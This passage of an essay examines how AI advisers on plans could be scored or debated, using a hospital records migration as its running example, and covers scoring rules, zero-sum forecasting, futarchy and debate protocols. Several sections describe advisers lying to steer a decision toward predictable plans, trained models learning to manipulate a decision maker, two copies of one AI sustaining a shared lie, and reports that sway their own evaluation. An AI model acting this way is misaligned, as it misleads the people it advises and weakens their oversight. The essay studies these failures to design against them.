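| Is the value a legitimate one? (1) | Should speed count at all when patients could be harmed? | Disputed |

Nine of the sixteen questions are factual as they stand. Six more are "partly" factual, meaning that they become factual once the hospital has said what it means by speed or safety. So two debaters could argue over most objections to a plan much as they would over a contract, although a judge can't check what will happen next weekend.

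None of the sixteen questions covers how much safety the hospital should give up to gain a month, so that would still be undecided after all sixteen were answered. According to Atkinson and colleagues, the difference is that with complete information only one set of beliefs would be rational, but different people could still rationally choose different goals and actions.

Walton and colleagues illustrate this with a town meeting about no-fault car insurance, which its supporters hope will make premiums affordable. One opponent objects that premiums won't fall. A supporter can answer with evidence, such as a place where they fell by 10 percent. Another opponent objects that the plan would unfairly make careful drivers pay for careless ones. A supporter can't answer this objection with statistics about premiums. In value-based argumentation, the formal theory that Walton and colleagues draw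 on, the objection succeeds unless the audience ranks affordability above fairness. In the example, somebody then suggests lowering premiums through more competition, which avoids the conflict without settling which value matters more.

### Wicked problems

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber reached similar conclusions from studying city planning. In *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973), they contrasted "tame" problems with "wicked" ones. Solving an equation and finding a checkmate in five moves are tame problems because there are agreed criteria for whether a solution is correct. Wicked problems, such as where to put a freeway or how to reduce crime, have no such criteria. Many people are entitled to judge a solution, but none has the authority to decide what counts as correct, so they describe it as better, worse or good enough. Planners stop working on a wicked problem when they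 run out of time, money or patience.

Rittel and Webber also argued that every attempt at a wicked problem changes the situation. A city can't build a freeway to see how it works and then undo the effects. If Plan A fails, the hospital can't simply move on to Plan B. By then the nurses distrust the new system, some records exist in only one of the two systems, and part of the budget is gone. Plan B would have to start from these conditions, which are different from those at the time of the earlier debate.

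The problem itself can change too, because how people describe it depends on which solutions they have in mind. Somebody may realise halfway through that the hospital's real trouble is that every ward keeps its notes differently, which no software will fix. A debate game with a fixed question has no obvious way to reward the debater who points this out. Walton and Toniolo want even the eight-stage model extended to cover changing circumstances and revisions to the opening question.

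These are good reasons for caution, but they don't all show that plans lack correct answers. A bomb disposal officer gets only one attempt, but there is still a right wire to cut. The claim that plans are never true or false rests on the other point, that nobody has the authority to define success, which is close to Kock's fourth step. Calling plans "better or worse" may also weaken that claim. If one plan can be better than another, perhaps one of them is best, and "Plan B is the best" would be true.

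### The judge's own standards

Someone who treats plans as answers can therefore drop the demand for a measure that binds everybody and ask instead which plan is best by a particular judge's own considered standards. If the judge is the head nurse, and after careful thought she would put safety far ahead of cost and speed, then Plan B is best by her standards, and a debater who tells her that Plan A suits her best is mistaken. This is close to Irving and Askell's standard of reflective equilibrium.

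The offer relies on a gap in Kock's argument. In his fourth step, Kock denies that people share a common measure, and in his fifth, he leaves each person to weigh the reasons alone. Neither step shows that one person's weighing has no definite result.

Kock could reply that this changes the subject. The debaters are arguing about a fact, namely what the head nurse would prefer, and they can get it right or wrong. But she has to choose a plan rather than predict her choice, and even after hearing an excellent prediction she can still ask whether to go along with it. That seems right, but it needn't worry anyone who wants to use debate, because reliably finding out which plan she would pick after long reflection would give her most of what she wanted from an adviser.

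The philosopher John Searle gives a better reply, which Atkinson and colleagues follow. He holds that people more often form a ranking of preferences through practical reasoning than bring one to it. The three academics chose their restaurant by distance, which wasn't among anyone's requirements when they started talking. If the head nurse works out her standards during the debate, the debaters are helping to create the answer they are arguing about. Two honest debates could leave her with different considered standards, and the winner of each would be right by the standards he had helped her form. To rule this out, a defender of debate has to claim that enough reflection would lead her to the same standards whatever she heard first. Researchers could test a small part of that claim by giving similar groups of people the same arguments in different orders.

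Naming a judge also settles a question that the hospital may want to leave open, which Marraud (2023) asks of the best proposal in *Group Identity in Public Deliberation*: "the best one for whom?" Choosing the head nurse over the finance director largely decides the choice of Plan B over Plan C. Holding a separate debate for each of them wouldn't solve this because, as Hitchcock and colleagues point out, the best option for a group can look second-best to every member. Suppose a fourth plan, to switch the wards in three stages over three months, is everyone's second choice. It would lose every debate held before a single judge, even though it might be the one plan they could all agree on.

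## The view that advisers on plans should be scored by results

In a debate, the judge's decision determines whether an adviser wins or loses, whatever happens to the hospital afterwards. The two views described so far disagree about whether the judge's choice can be correct, but neither makes an adviser's reward depend on the plan's results. On a third view, this is a mistake. Advisers should forecast the results of each plan, and the hospital should use the forecasts to choose one. Once the results are known, the hospital should reward each adviser according to how accurate their forecast for the chosen plan was.

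Scoring advisers by results would repair some of the weaknesses of debate. If the judge and both debaters wrongly believe that ward managers will keep up the daily check for a year, more debate may not expose the flaw in a plan that relies on it. But an adviser who gave the check a 95 percent chance of lasting the year will score very badly when the managers stop in month four. The nurse with twenty years' experience may be unable to write down why a weekend switch would go badly, but she can still estimate the probability that it will, and after enough forecasts the hospital will know how accurate her estimates are.

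Paying for forecasts works well for the weather but much less well for plans, because a forecast about a plan can change which plan a hospital chooses.

### How a scoring rule rewards honesty

A scoring rule is a formula that turns a forecast and an outcome into a payment. It is proper if forecasters expect no other report to earn them more than reporting the probabilities they believe would, and strictly proper if they expect every other report to earn them less. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat fee of $5 is proper, since lying pays no better than honesty, but gives nobody a reason to be accurate.

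The logarithmic rule is strictly proper. A forecaster's score is the natural logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened. Scores are zero or negative, so they work as penalties. If a plan succeeds, a forecaster who gave success a probability of 0.9 scores ln 0.9, about -0.11, and one who gave it 0.1 scores about -2.30.

Suppose an adviser believes that a plan will succeed with probability q and reports p. The expected score is

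q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression as p changes is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which is zero only when p equals q, so an adviser does best by reporting honestly. An adviser who believes the probability is 0.7 and reports 0.7 has an expected score of about −0.61. Exaggerating to 0.9 lowers the expected score to about −0.76.

Even an honest forecaster expects a better score on events that are closer to certain. The expected score is about -0.69 for an event with probability 0.5, -0.56 for one with probability 0.25, and -0.06 for one with probability 0.01. A weather forecaster can't change the weather to get a better score, but an adviser on plans can steer the hospital towards a plan whose result is easy to predict.

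### Why the worse plan can pay better

Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm showed the problem in 2010 with an example that fits the hospital. Suppose a plan succeeds if every ward is using the new records system within a year and no patient has been seriously harmed by the change. Plan B, the gradual switch, succeeds with probability 0.5, and Plan A, the weekend switch, with probability 0.25. One adviser knows both probabilities. The hospital will take whichever plan the adviser rates higher and pay the adviser by the logarithmic rule.

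An honest adviser reports 0.25 for Plan A and 0.5 for Plan B. The hospital takes Plan B, and the adviser expects a score of ln 0.5, about -0.69. A dishonest adviser tells the truth about Plan A but reports 0.2 for Plan B. The hospital now takes Plan A, and the adviser expects a score of 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75, about -0.56. The lie has halved the hospital's chance of success and raised the adviser's expected score. Nobody can detect the lie from the results, because the only false forecast was for the plan that the hospital didn't carry out.

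This adviser would do even better with a plan that is certain to fail, because correctly forecasting certain failure scores zero, the highest possible score. Hudson (2024) gives an extreme version of this worry in *Joint Scoring Rules*, writing that "a dead human is much more predictable than a live one".

Othman and Sandholm proved that a cleverer formula can't remove the problem while four conditions hold.

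1. A single adviser forecasts the results of every plan.
2. The decision maker always takes the plan whose forecast she likes best.
3. She can score only the forecast for that plan, because she never sees the results of the others.
4. The scoring rule is symmetric, meaning that it treats all outcomes alike and contains no judgement about which are good.

Under these conditions, no scoring rule can guarantee both that the adviser is honest about the best plan and that the decision maker takes it. The fourth condition matters because a rule that rewards success more than failure can provide both guarantees, and Othman and Sandholm found such rules for decisions with only two outcomes, good and bad. A symmetric rule is attractive because whoever writes it doesn't have to rank every possible outcome first.

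The theorem requires honesty only about the best plan, which is easier to secure than honesty about every plan. Chen and colleagues prove that, under any scoring formula, an adviser has no reason to be accurate about a plan that has no chance of being tried.

Paying advisers for improving on earlier forecasts, as some betting markets do, creates a different bad incentive, especially for critics. In an example from Chen and colleagues, a company is choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of making a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. One expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's real chance is only 1/3. If the expert says so, the company invests in wind, and the expert earns nothing because the correction about solar is never scored. If the expert also claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and the expert expects to earn 2/9 of a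 point for the solar correction under a common scoring rule. A critic who finds a flaw in a plan is therefore rewarded for it only if the company goes ahead with that plan.

### Leaving the choice partly to chance

Chen and colleagues drop the second condition. The decision maker gives every plan some chance of being chosen, draws one at random, and divides the adviser's score by the probability of drawing that plan. They compare her to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question on each exam. Students who know which questions are likely to be marked neglect the others. But if any question might be marked, and the less likely ones carry proportionally more marks, each student's expected grade is the same as if the assistant had marked everything.

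Suppose the hospital takes the plan with the better forecast 95 percent of the time and the other plan 5 percent of the time. It multiplies the adviser's score by about 1.05 when it takes the first and by 20 when it takes the second. The probabilities cancel out, so the adviser's expected score is the sum of the scores for both plans, whichever one is favoured. An honest adviser expects about -1.26. One who lies by putting Plan B at 0.2 expects about -1.48, because the low forecast no longer keeps Plan B from being tried.

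To get this honesty, the hospital must sometimes take the worse plan, which lowers its chance of success from 50 percent to 48.75 percent (0.95 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.25). On average it loses one success in every eighty such decisions, which many hospitals would accept in return for honest advice. But the loss is greater if the worse plan could do serious harm. If it would destroy the patients' records, few boards would accept a 5 percent risk of taking it, and advisers might reasonably doubt that the board would carry it out if the random draw selected it.

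Hudson notes that as the probability shrinks, the amount of training data needed grows without limit. If the hospital takes the bad plan once in 10,000 decisions, it has to multiply that plan's score by 10,000. A system in training would therefore learn almost nothing about the plan for thousands of rounds and then receive an enormous reward or penalty.

Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, simulated both kinds of choice. A decision maker had to choose between two urns and wanted a red one. Two thirds of the balls in a red urn were red, compared with one third in a blue urn. Several learning programs received private clues about the urns and revised a shared forecast in turn. When the decision maker chose at random and scaled the scores, the programs quickly learned to forecast accurately, as efficiently as a single program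 that had all the clues. When she always chose the urn forecast as more likely to be red, they learned to manipulate one another's forecasts, yet the decisions were often surprisingly good. The theorem therefore means that the decision maker can't rely on the forecasts of an adviser with a bad incentive, not that such an adviser always does much harm. However, choosing between two urns is much simpler than making decisions in a hospital, so the simulation's results may not hold there.

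### Advisers with a stake in the decision

The advisers discussed so far want only a high score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) considers an expert who also cares what the decision maker does. For example, a mayor will hold a ceremony in the park unless the chance of rain is too high, in which case she will rent a banquet hall. The weather forecaster is related to the hall's owner, so the forecaster has a reason to predict rain.

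Boutilier's remedy is a compensation rule, which pays the expert to cancel out their interest in the decision, leaving only an ordinary proper score as an incentive. If the forecaster would gain a benefit worth 10 when the mayor books the hall, she can pay the forecaster 10 whenever she chooses the park, on top of a score for accuracy. The forecaster then gets 10 either way and can earn more only by forecasting well.

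To set the payment, the mayor has to know how much the forecaster cares. If the benefit is really worth 14, the forecaster still has an incentive of 4 to predict rain, and near the mayor's threshold a small lie can change the decision. Boutilier proves limits on how far such an expert will distort the forecast and how much the decision maker can lose as a result. The limits are tighter when the scoring rule punishes small errors more severely near the threshold. This is useful for a hospital that can estimate what a supplier stands to gain from a contract. It helps much less with an AI adviser whose aims are hidden, because the hospital would need to know those aims.

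The mayor also has an easier problem than the hospital because her choice of where to hold the ceremony doesn't affect whether it rains, so she can always check whether the forecast was right. Compensation rules remove the expert's stake in a decision, but they don't reveal the results of plans that nobody carried out.

### A share in the result

The hospital could give the adviser the same interest in the decision as its own, instead of cancelling the adviser's interest. This drops the fourth condition, since the payment now depends on how good the outcome is. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer study an expert who recommends an action and forecasts its result. They show that every payment rule that keeps such an expert honest amounts to giving or selling the expert shares in the decision maker's project. Each share pays, say, one dollar per unit of utility, which measures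 how good the result is for the decision maker. An expert who owns shares wants the project to go as well as possible and therefore recommends the best action.

Selling the shares at rising prices also reveals the expert's forecast, because the expert keeps buying until the next share costs more than it is worth. If the expert stops at $60, the decision maker learns that the expert expects 60 units of utility from the recommended plan.

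She can't use this method to get any other forecast. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that a rule that keeps the recommendation honest can strictly reward the expert for accuracy about expected utility, but not about anything else, such as the probability of a particular accident. Rewarding accuracy about the accident as well would again favour plans whose results are easy to predict. The hospital might therefore learn that Plan B is worth 60 but have no reason to trust the adviser's forecast of medication errors, which it needs in order to prepare for them.

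When several experts advise, none can be allowed to profit if the project fails. In the debate game, a critic wins by defeating a plan, whereas a critic with shares would want the hospital to reject Plan A only if it would do something better instead. That motive is more useful when choosing between imperfect plans. But the same mathematics makes it hard to reward a critic for finding something important. Two pieces of evidence that lead an expert to expect equally good results must in general earn the expert the same reward, even if one overturns the hospital's decision and the other doesn't.

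Paying experts a share of the profit can be expensive. *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, by Oesterheld and Conitzer, covers the case where experts have to spend effort on research that the employer can't observe. The contract with the best worst-case guarantee pays each of n experts a fraction 1/(n + 1) of the profit, so a single expert gets half, and four experts get a fifth each, which leaves the employer with a fifth. An AI system in training receives a score rather than money, so this cost falls mainly on people who hire human experts.

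Developers of AI advisers face a different problem, because somebody has to measure utility. For a company, profit may be close enough. A hospital would have to combine safety, cost and speed into one number, and the head nurse and the finance director disagree about how to do that. Hudson adds that the method can fail when the outcome changes what the decision maker wants or her ability to report it honestly. An adviser rewarded in proportion to the hospital's satisfaction would benefit from a plan that kept medication errors out of the records.

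### Two forecasters scored against each other

Hudson keeps the symmetric rule and still lets the hospital take the plan that looks best, but drops the first condition by consulting at least two advisers. Each adviser's payment is its own score on the chosen plan minus the average score of the others. The payments therefore add up to zero, as they do in a debate, but the plan's result decides who wins, rather than a judge. For each plan, the hospital believes the most favourable forecast it receives, and it then takes the plan with the best of these forecasts.

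The table shows what two advisers expect to earn in the hospital example under the logarithmic rule. Any forecast it doesn't mention is honest.

| Reports | Plan chosen | Adviser 1 | Adviser 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are honest | B | 0 | 0 |
| Adviser 1 puts Plan B at 0.2 | B | -0.22 | +0.22 |
| Adviser 1 puts Plan A at 0.9 | A | -1.19 | +1.19 |
| Both put Plan B at 0.2 | A | 0 | 0 |

Steering the hospital towards a predictable plan no longer benefits an adviser, because it raises the rival's score as much as the adviser's own. Under Hudson's Theorem 2, the hospital takes the best plan in every equilibrium, and all the advisers tell the truth about that plan. An equilibrium here is a set of reports from which no adviser can gain by changing only its own report.

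The proof first shows that every adviser's expected payment in equilibrium is zero. With two advisers, this follows because either can secure zero by copying the other and the payments add up to zero. So if a lie lets any adviser expect more than zero, the reports are not in equilibrium. Suppose first that an adviser overstates a plan until it looks better than the best plan really is, and the hospital takes an overstated plan. A rival can forecast that plan honestly and outscore the liar without changing the decision, since the hospital believes the more optimistic forecast. Now suppose that an adviser understates the best plan. If a rival forecasts it honestly, the hospital will believe the rival and take the plan, and the rival will again outscore the liar, so neither lie can be part of an equilibrium.

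In the last row of the table, for example, both advisers have understated the merits of Plan B, and the hospital has chosen the worse plan. Either adviser could gain 0.22 by reporting truthfully instead. Hudson also proves that a symmetric rule can achieve this kind of honesty only if it is zero-sum, so developers shouldn't expect this honesty to arise by accident.

The theorem assumes that all the advisers know the true probabilities. Real advisers know different things. The nurse knows how tired staff behave on a night shift, and the supplier's engineer knows how often the software crashes. Hudson lists this assumption as the main theoretical gap to close. The theorem also assumes that advisers care only about their scores. If two copies of one AI system both wanted Plan A for other reasons, they could stay in the last row of the table indefinitely. The lie would not lower their scores,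 and each would forgo a gain of only 0.22.

Advisers have little incentive to be honest about plans that the hospital doesn't take. Those forecasts are never scored, so an adviser gains nothing by lying about them but usually loses nothing either. Only a drastic lie is risky. If one adviser said that Plan A was almost certain to fail, the other could exaggerate Plan A's chances until the hospital took it, and would then win because its own forecast was less wrong. In this example, an adviser can put Plan A's chance of success anywhere between about 0.08 and 0.5 before a rival can profit in this way. The hospital would know that Plan B is better but have little idea how much better.

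If the hospital randomises only among plans it would seriously consider, Hudson's advisers have a strict incentive to be honest about all of those plans, and the hospital never has to risk a terrible one. This is an improvement on the rule that every plan must have some chance of being chosen.

Hudson tested the idea in a small artificial world with eight possible actions, eight possible outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated decision maker with random preferences tended to choose the actions with the best forecasts. The training procedure let the forecasting model learn from its own influence on the choice. Ordinary training made the model very accurate about whichever action the decision maker took, because the model steered the decision maker towards predictable actions. The model's accuracy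 across all eight actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the decision maker's results stopped improving. Under zero-sum training, both accuracy and results kept rising.

In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to manipulate. Zero-sum training between two different forecasts from the same model reduced manipulation faster and more completely than only removing the incentive to manipulate. The findings barely changed with a different scoring rule, more than two forecasters or a decision maker who averaged the forecasts. They show that the mechanism can work when training strongly encourages manipulation. But the experimental environment had no language or long plans, and the competing forecasts came from a single model, so the results provide little evidence about advisers with different information or aims.

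### Who decides how the plan turned out

Somebody still has to record whether Plan B succeeded. If the hospital asks an AI model to read all the reports and judge the result, an adviser can write a report that influences the verdict, for example by defining success as "no ward closed" and leaving out medication errors. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) proposes that an adviser's report can influence which plan the hospital chooses, but must not "write its own answer key" by influencing how the result is judged.

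Della Penna calls the arrangement settlement factorization and illustrates it with a customer who, much like the hospital, wants to move a computer system. The institution turns each report into a structured record of claims, forecasts and sources. It makes a public decision, and may use every report to do so. It then produces a label for each adviser, which is the official finding used to calculate that adviser's payment. The label is based on evidence outside the adviser's own report, such as hidden tests, a later audit or other people's judgements. Last, the institution writes an explanation from these records. At the hospital, the label for Plan B's proposer might come from the pharmacy's error log.

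The separation is rarely perfect, so Della Penna works out what a leak costs. Let ε be the largest change that an adviser's report can make to the probability of any finding about the adviser's work, and let L be the most that the payment can vary with the finding. The advantage of honesty then shrinks by at most 2Lε. Half of this comes from manipulating the label, and half from telling a biased evaluator what it likes to hear. If an honest adviser expects to earn γ more than a dishonest one, and the adviser's private interest in the decision is worth at most D, honesty still pays as long as

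γ > D + 2Lε.

Suppose γ is 1, L is 10 and D is 0.3. A leak of 3 percent costs 0.6, and adding D brings the total to 0.9, which is less than honesty's advantage of 1. A leak of 4 percent costs 0.8, which raises the total to 1.1, so the guarantee no longer holds. The hospital can restore it by doubling all the payments. This doubles γ and L but not D, so honesty's advantage becomes 2 and the total against it 1.9. With a leak of 6 percent, however, the cost of the leak alone exceeds the advantage of honesty at any level of payment. Raising the payments can therefore outweigh an adviser's interest in the plan, but it can't make up for an evaluator that the adviser controls.

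Debate looks bad by this standard, because the label that rewards a debater is the judge's verdict, which the debater spends the whole game trying to influence. Defenders can answer that the opponent is meant to correct that influence. Della Penna also allows an adviser to affect the label when the incentives have been shown to be sound. This has been shown for some fixed-answer questions, assuming the judge settles the leaf claims correctly. For a plan, the hospital could combine the two methods by letting advisers argue before it chooses and paying them afterwards according to the error log.

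But the log takes a year to fill, and the hospital replaces its records system perhaps once a decade. A single result is also weak evidence about an adviser, because a plan with an even chance of success fails half the time. Developers would therefore have to train AI advisers on many small decisions with quick results and hope that the honesty carried over to large ones. If the plan was to erase the old records, a low score for the adviser would come too late to save them.

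### What a plan causes and what its adoption reveals

Even an accurate, honestly scored forecast may not show what a plan would cause. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed futarchy, a system in which betting markets guide policy. Traders bet on what will happen if the government adopts a policy, and they get their money back if it doesn't. The prices are supposed to show which policy would work best. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (Dynomight, 2025) objects that they show what tends to happen when a government adopts a policy, which can differ from what the policy causes. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) had already made the same objection, using a presidential election as the example.

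Suppose the hospital's board would risk Plan A, the weekend switch, only if it privately knew that the old system was about to collapse. An adviser forecasts what will happen if the board adopts Plan A. Adoption would be a sign of a crisis, so the correct forecast is pessimistic, and a proper scoring rule rewards the adviser for giving it. But Plan A might be the best plan available in that crisis. The rule rewards the adviser for estimating P(success | A), the probability of success given that the board adopts Plan A, but the board needs P(success | do(A)), the probability of success if it carried out Plan A regardless of its reasons.

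If a board published everything it knows and promised to follow the forecasts, its choice would reveal nothing private. Dynomight argues that the problem would remain, because the choice would also reflect what other advisers know. Imagine a market that will flip one of two coins, whichever has the higher price, and pay a dollar for heads. Coin A lands heads 60 percent of the time. Coin B always lands the same way, and you think there is a 59 percent chance that it is heads. Other traders may discover which way Coin B lands. If it always lands heads, they will push its price up and you will win. If it always lands tails, they will push its price down, the market won't flip it, and you will get your money back. It therefore makes sense to pay more for Coin B, even though you think it is less likely to land heads.

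Dynomight also proves that changing the payouts won't help as long as bets are refunded when a plan doesn't go ahead. Two traders may agree about everything that happens in the cases where the plan goes ahead but disagree about what it would have achieved in the cases where it doesn't. They then disagree about how good the plan is, but they expect the same return from every possible bet, so no payout formula can make them bid differently.

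In a reply under Dynomight's essay, one commenter argues that paying extra for a doubtful plan is safe only while the bid is unlikely to decide the outcome, because the market will then probably cancel the bet. Once the plan is close to winning, a trader who overpays may find that the bet stands. The prices of unlikely plans would then be unreliable, but the market might still pick the best plan. This weakens the objection, since the hospital mainly needs to know which plan is best. It doesn't answer the case of the crisis, where the price is misleading because of what the board knows. Hanson argued in the same discussion that traders and decision makers should use the same kind of probability, but he didn't say which kind. Using the same kind makes the market consistent with the decision, but it still doesn't show the board what Plan A would cause.

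Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025) gives the stronger reply, that prices conditional on random decisions solve the problem. If a lottery sometimes picks the plan, those choices carry no information about a crisis or about what other traders know, and the results show what the plan causes, as in a randomised medical trial. Hudson's theorem avoids the difficulty differently, by assuming advisers who all know the true probabilities and so have nothing to learn from the choice. Once advisers know different things, choosing at random is again the reliable remedy, with the loss that Chen and colleagues calculated. The hospital can accept that loss when it would be willing to try either of two plans. It has no results to score for a plan that it would never risk, so the adviser's number remains untested unless debaters can work out the consequences inside the debate.

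## Whether argument can show what a rejected plan would have done

The hospital never sees the results of a plan it turns down, so debaters would have to work out that plan's consequences by argument. The hidden coin that Irving and colleagues thought useless to debate shows a limit of this approach. They mention it while discussing questions too large for a judge to read, such as one about an enormous photograph of the sky. The debaters may show the judge small pieces of the photograph, which they can't fake, so if Bob lies about a patch of sky, Alice can reveal that patch. She has nothing to reveal about the hidden coin, so the judge might as well guess.

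A rejected plan is in one respect even harder to debate than a coin toss that has already happened, because the plan was never carried out and so has no actual outcome. But the debaters can show the judge a great deal about the plan's starting conditions, such as how many technicians are on the rota and how late the supplier's recent deliveries were. The judge then needs a reliable way to predict the outcome from those facts.

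### Halving a long process

When fixed rules determine every step, debate can show what a rejected plan would have done, because the debaters can keep halving the process, as they did to expose the false count of primes. Suppose Plan A includes a program that moves the hospital's records in 1,024 batches. Alice claims that every allergy list will be intact after the last batch, and Bob claims that some will be lost. After ten rounds of halving, they disagree about a single batch. The judge applies the program's rules to that batch and sees who is right.

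So a judge can sometimes learn what would have happened even if the hospital never runs the program. However, the debaters must be able to describe the state of the process at any point, and the honest one must be able to calculate it. They can realistically do this for a database, but not for a hospital full of people.

### Twelve likely events

The method also fails when chance affects the outcome. Suppose the weekend switch depends on twelve events, such as a delivery arriving on Friday and a technician staying healthy, and each has a probability of 0.8. Alice tells a story in which all twelve go well. Bob can't show that any step is wrong, because each is likely on its own. But if the events are independent, the chance that all twelve happen is 0.8¹², or about 7 percent.

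Halving the story makes it more convincing. The chance that everything goes well is 26 percent for six of the events, 51 percent for three, and 80 percent for one, so the judge ends up checking the most believable piece. Requiring the most likely story wouldn't help either, because Alice's story is already the most likely. Any story in which one particular thing goes wrong has a probability below 2 percent, but there are so many stories with mishaps that together they account for the other 93 percent.

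Irving and colleagues considered fixing the random numbers in advance, as part of the question, which would make the process deterministic again. They expected that realistic systems couldn't learn to play this version, especially if the process was chaotic. Bob could also look for a statistic that exposes Alice. Here he could point out that nothing went wrong in twelve attempts, when two or three failures would be normal. Irving and colleagues doubted that such a statistic always exists. For arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence, they suggested making debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent could attack a weak point only if the debater who made it had overstated their confidence.

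### Letting neither side choose the accidents

The repair that Brown-Cohen and colleagues published five years later also starts from stated probabilities. It applies to a procedure, M, whose result can vary between runs. Alice claims that the result is yes at least two thirds of the time, and Bob disputes this. They go through M's steps in order.

1. Alice states the probability that the next event happens, given the earlier events on which it depends.
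2. Alice and Bob each supply a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two and drop any whole number, so 0.55 and 0.70 give 0.25.
3. If the result is no higher than Alice's probability, the event happens in the story. Otherwise it doesn't.
4. Bob can stop the debate at any step and challenge Alice's probability. The judge then draws many fresh samples of that step under the same conditions. Alice loses if their frequency is too far from the probability she stated, and wins if it isn't.
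5. If Bob never stops the debate, the end of the story gives M's result and decides who wins.

If either debater picks a number uniformly at random, the result in step 2 is uniformly random whatever the other picks, so one honest debater keeps the draw fair. To keep the numbers secret, the debaters get them from separate copies of each other. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, reduced each step to a few lines of code. If Bob accepts the probability, the program draws the event, and if he rejects it, the judge decides and the debate ends.

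Alice can no longer arrange a perfect weekend. If she honestly states a probability of 0.8 for each of the twelve events, she gets a perfect weekend 7 percent of the time. She could raise that to 54 percent by stating 0.95 for each, but all twelve numbers would be false, and Bob needs to challenge only one.

Theorem 6.2 in the same paper guarantees that if M returns yes more than two thirds of the time, an honest Alice wins with probability at least 3/5, whatever Bob does. If M returns yes less than one third of the time, an honest Bob keeps Alice's chance of winning to 2/5 or less. Taking the majority verdict from about 130 repetitions would raise the chance of a correct verdict from 60 percent to 99 percent. The number of samples the judge needs doesn't grow with the length of M. *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a computer-checked version of the proof.

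The theorem gives no guarantee when the probability is between one third and two thirds, so it doesn't cover a plan with an even chance of success. The debaters could instead ask whether the plan would succeed in more than 40 of 100 simulated attempts. For a plan with an even chance, the answer would almost always be yes, but the new question would make M longer and more sensitive to small errors.

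That sensitivity matters because the theorem also requires M to satisfy a Lipschitz condition. If all the probabilities in M change by at most some amount, the probability that its result is yes must change by no more than K times that amount. Alice's probabilities are estimates, so they will always be slightly wrong. Without the condition, thousands of errors too small for Bob to challenge could add up to a wrong verdict. When K is 1, errors of one percentage point throughout M shift the final probability by at most one point. But a plan that needs twelve independent events to go right, each with a 99 percent chance, succeeds 88.6 percent of the time. If each chance drops to 98 percent, the plan succeeds only 78.5 percent of the time. K is at least 10 here because a one-point change in each chance lowers the plan's chance of success by about ten points.

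### Twenty million samples

Brown-Cohen and colleagues set d = 150K and have the judge draw 192d² ln 100 samples when Bob challenges a step. When K is 1, that comes to

192 × 150² × ln 100 ≈ 19.9 million.

The number of samples is so large because the judge has to detect errors of about 1/600, or a sixth of a percentage point. This number grows with the square of K, so the plan with twelve necessary events would need about two billion.

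These constants are not optimised, because the proof uses a loose version of a standard bound on sampling error. A sharper bound, Hoeffding's inequality, gives the same assurance for the judge's check with about 3.3 million samples. The computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers to trust those if in doubt. But even with better constants, measuring a probability precisely takes far more samples than checking whether an answer is right.

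Newer protocols avoid this burden by leaving chance out. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026), the judge questions a single AI model and repeatedly restores it to an earlier saved state, so that its answers can't depend on questions asked after that state was saved. In tests on computations that query an image classifier up to 67 million times, the judge had to query it only about 76 times. The method also doesn't need an honest debater, but it assumes that each question to the oracle has one fixed reply, and that the result would stay the same if a small fraction of the replies changed. Li and colleagues also model human judgement as a fixed yes or no. A judge could ask a question about chance that has a fixed answer, such as whether the delivery is at least 70 percent likely to arrive, but then the oracle would need access to the probability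 that the debaters are arguing about.

### What the judge can sample

For plans, the main difficulty is that the judge is supposed to repeat the disputed step under the same conditions, not the number of samples she needs. She can repeat a dice roll or a run of a computer program that uses random numbers, but not a delivery due on one particular Friday. If the hospital rejects Plan A, nobody will place the order.

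She can, however, ask many people what they expect. In the caffeine review, Brown-Cohen and colleagues have Alice state a probability of 3/4 that a person would find a clear flaw in one of the studies. Bob challenges this, and human raters assess the study. If the fraction who agree about the flaw is close enough to 3/4, Alice wins. This test makes sense when the question is how people would judge a study. If the judge used it for the delivery, she would learn how many people predict it will arrive. The theorem would then guarantee that the verdict matches those predictions, but not that the predictions are accurate.

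Even a match with people's predictions can mislead. Suppose that every rater thinks the delivery has an 80 percent chance of arriving. If the judge asks them whether it will arrive, they will all answer yes, so Alice, if honest, will state a probability of 1. If the same is true of all twelve events, the protocol produces a perfect weekend every time, even though everyone is honest and such a weekend has only a 7 percent chance. To prevent this, the judge should ask each rater for a probability and then draw a yes or a no at random with that probability. The samples would then reflect the raters' average forecast. She also has to tell the raters what has already happened in the story, since flu among the technicians on Friday changes the odds for Saturday.

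Adding more raters won't correct a mistake they all make. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes a debate that Alice can win only if her argument would survive errors in a small fraction, ε, of the human replies. Commenting on the proposal, Wei Dai asks how anyone could check the size of ε by experiment, given that many of the questions have no source of true answers. What a rejected plan would have done is a question of this kind. Paying advisers by results would expose bad forecasts only for the plan the hospital carried out.

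AI forecasters could supply 20 million samples more cheaply than people could, but they share mistakes too. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) cites a finding that language models' errors are more than 60 percent correlated, so averaging their forecasts leaves an error that more samples can't remove. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts became more accurate when three different models reviewed one another's work, but not when identical models did. This is a concern for debate, which usually sets a system against a copy of itself. The copy may catch a mistake in an argument, but it probably has the same wrong expectations about deliveries.

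### Other hospitals and simulated ones

The hospital can replace some predictions with real outcomes. This is easiest for Plan C, because the old system's log shows how often the system has failed and how well earlier patches worked. For Plan A, the closest thing to fresh samples is other hospitals that switched in one weekend. If 40 hospitals tried it and 10 of them lost their medication charts for more than an hour, the estimated risk would be 25 percent, with a margin of error of about 13 points either way. That is far less precise than the theorem requires, but more than enough to refute a claim by Alice that the risk is 2 percent.

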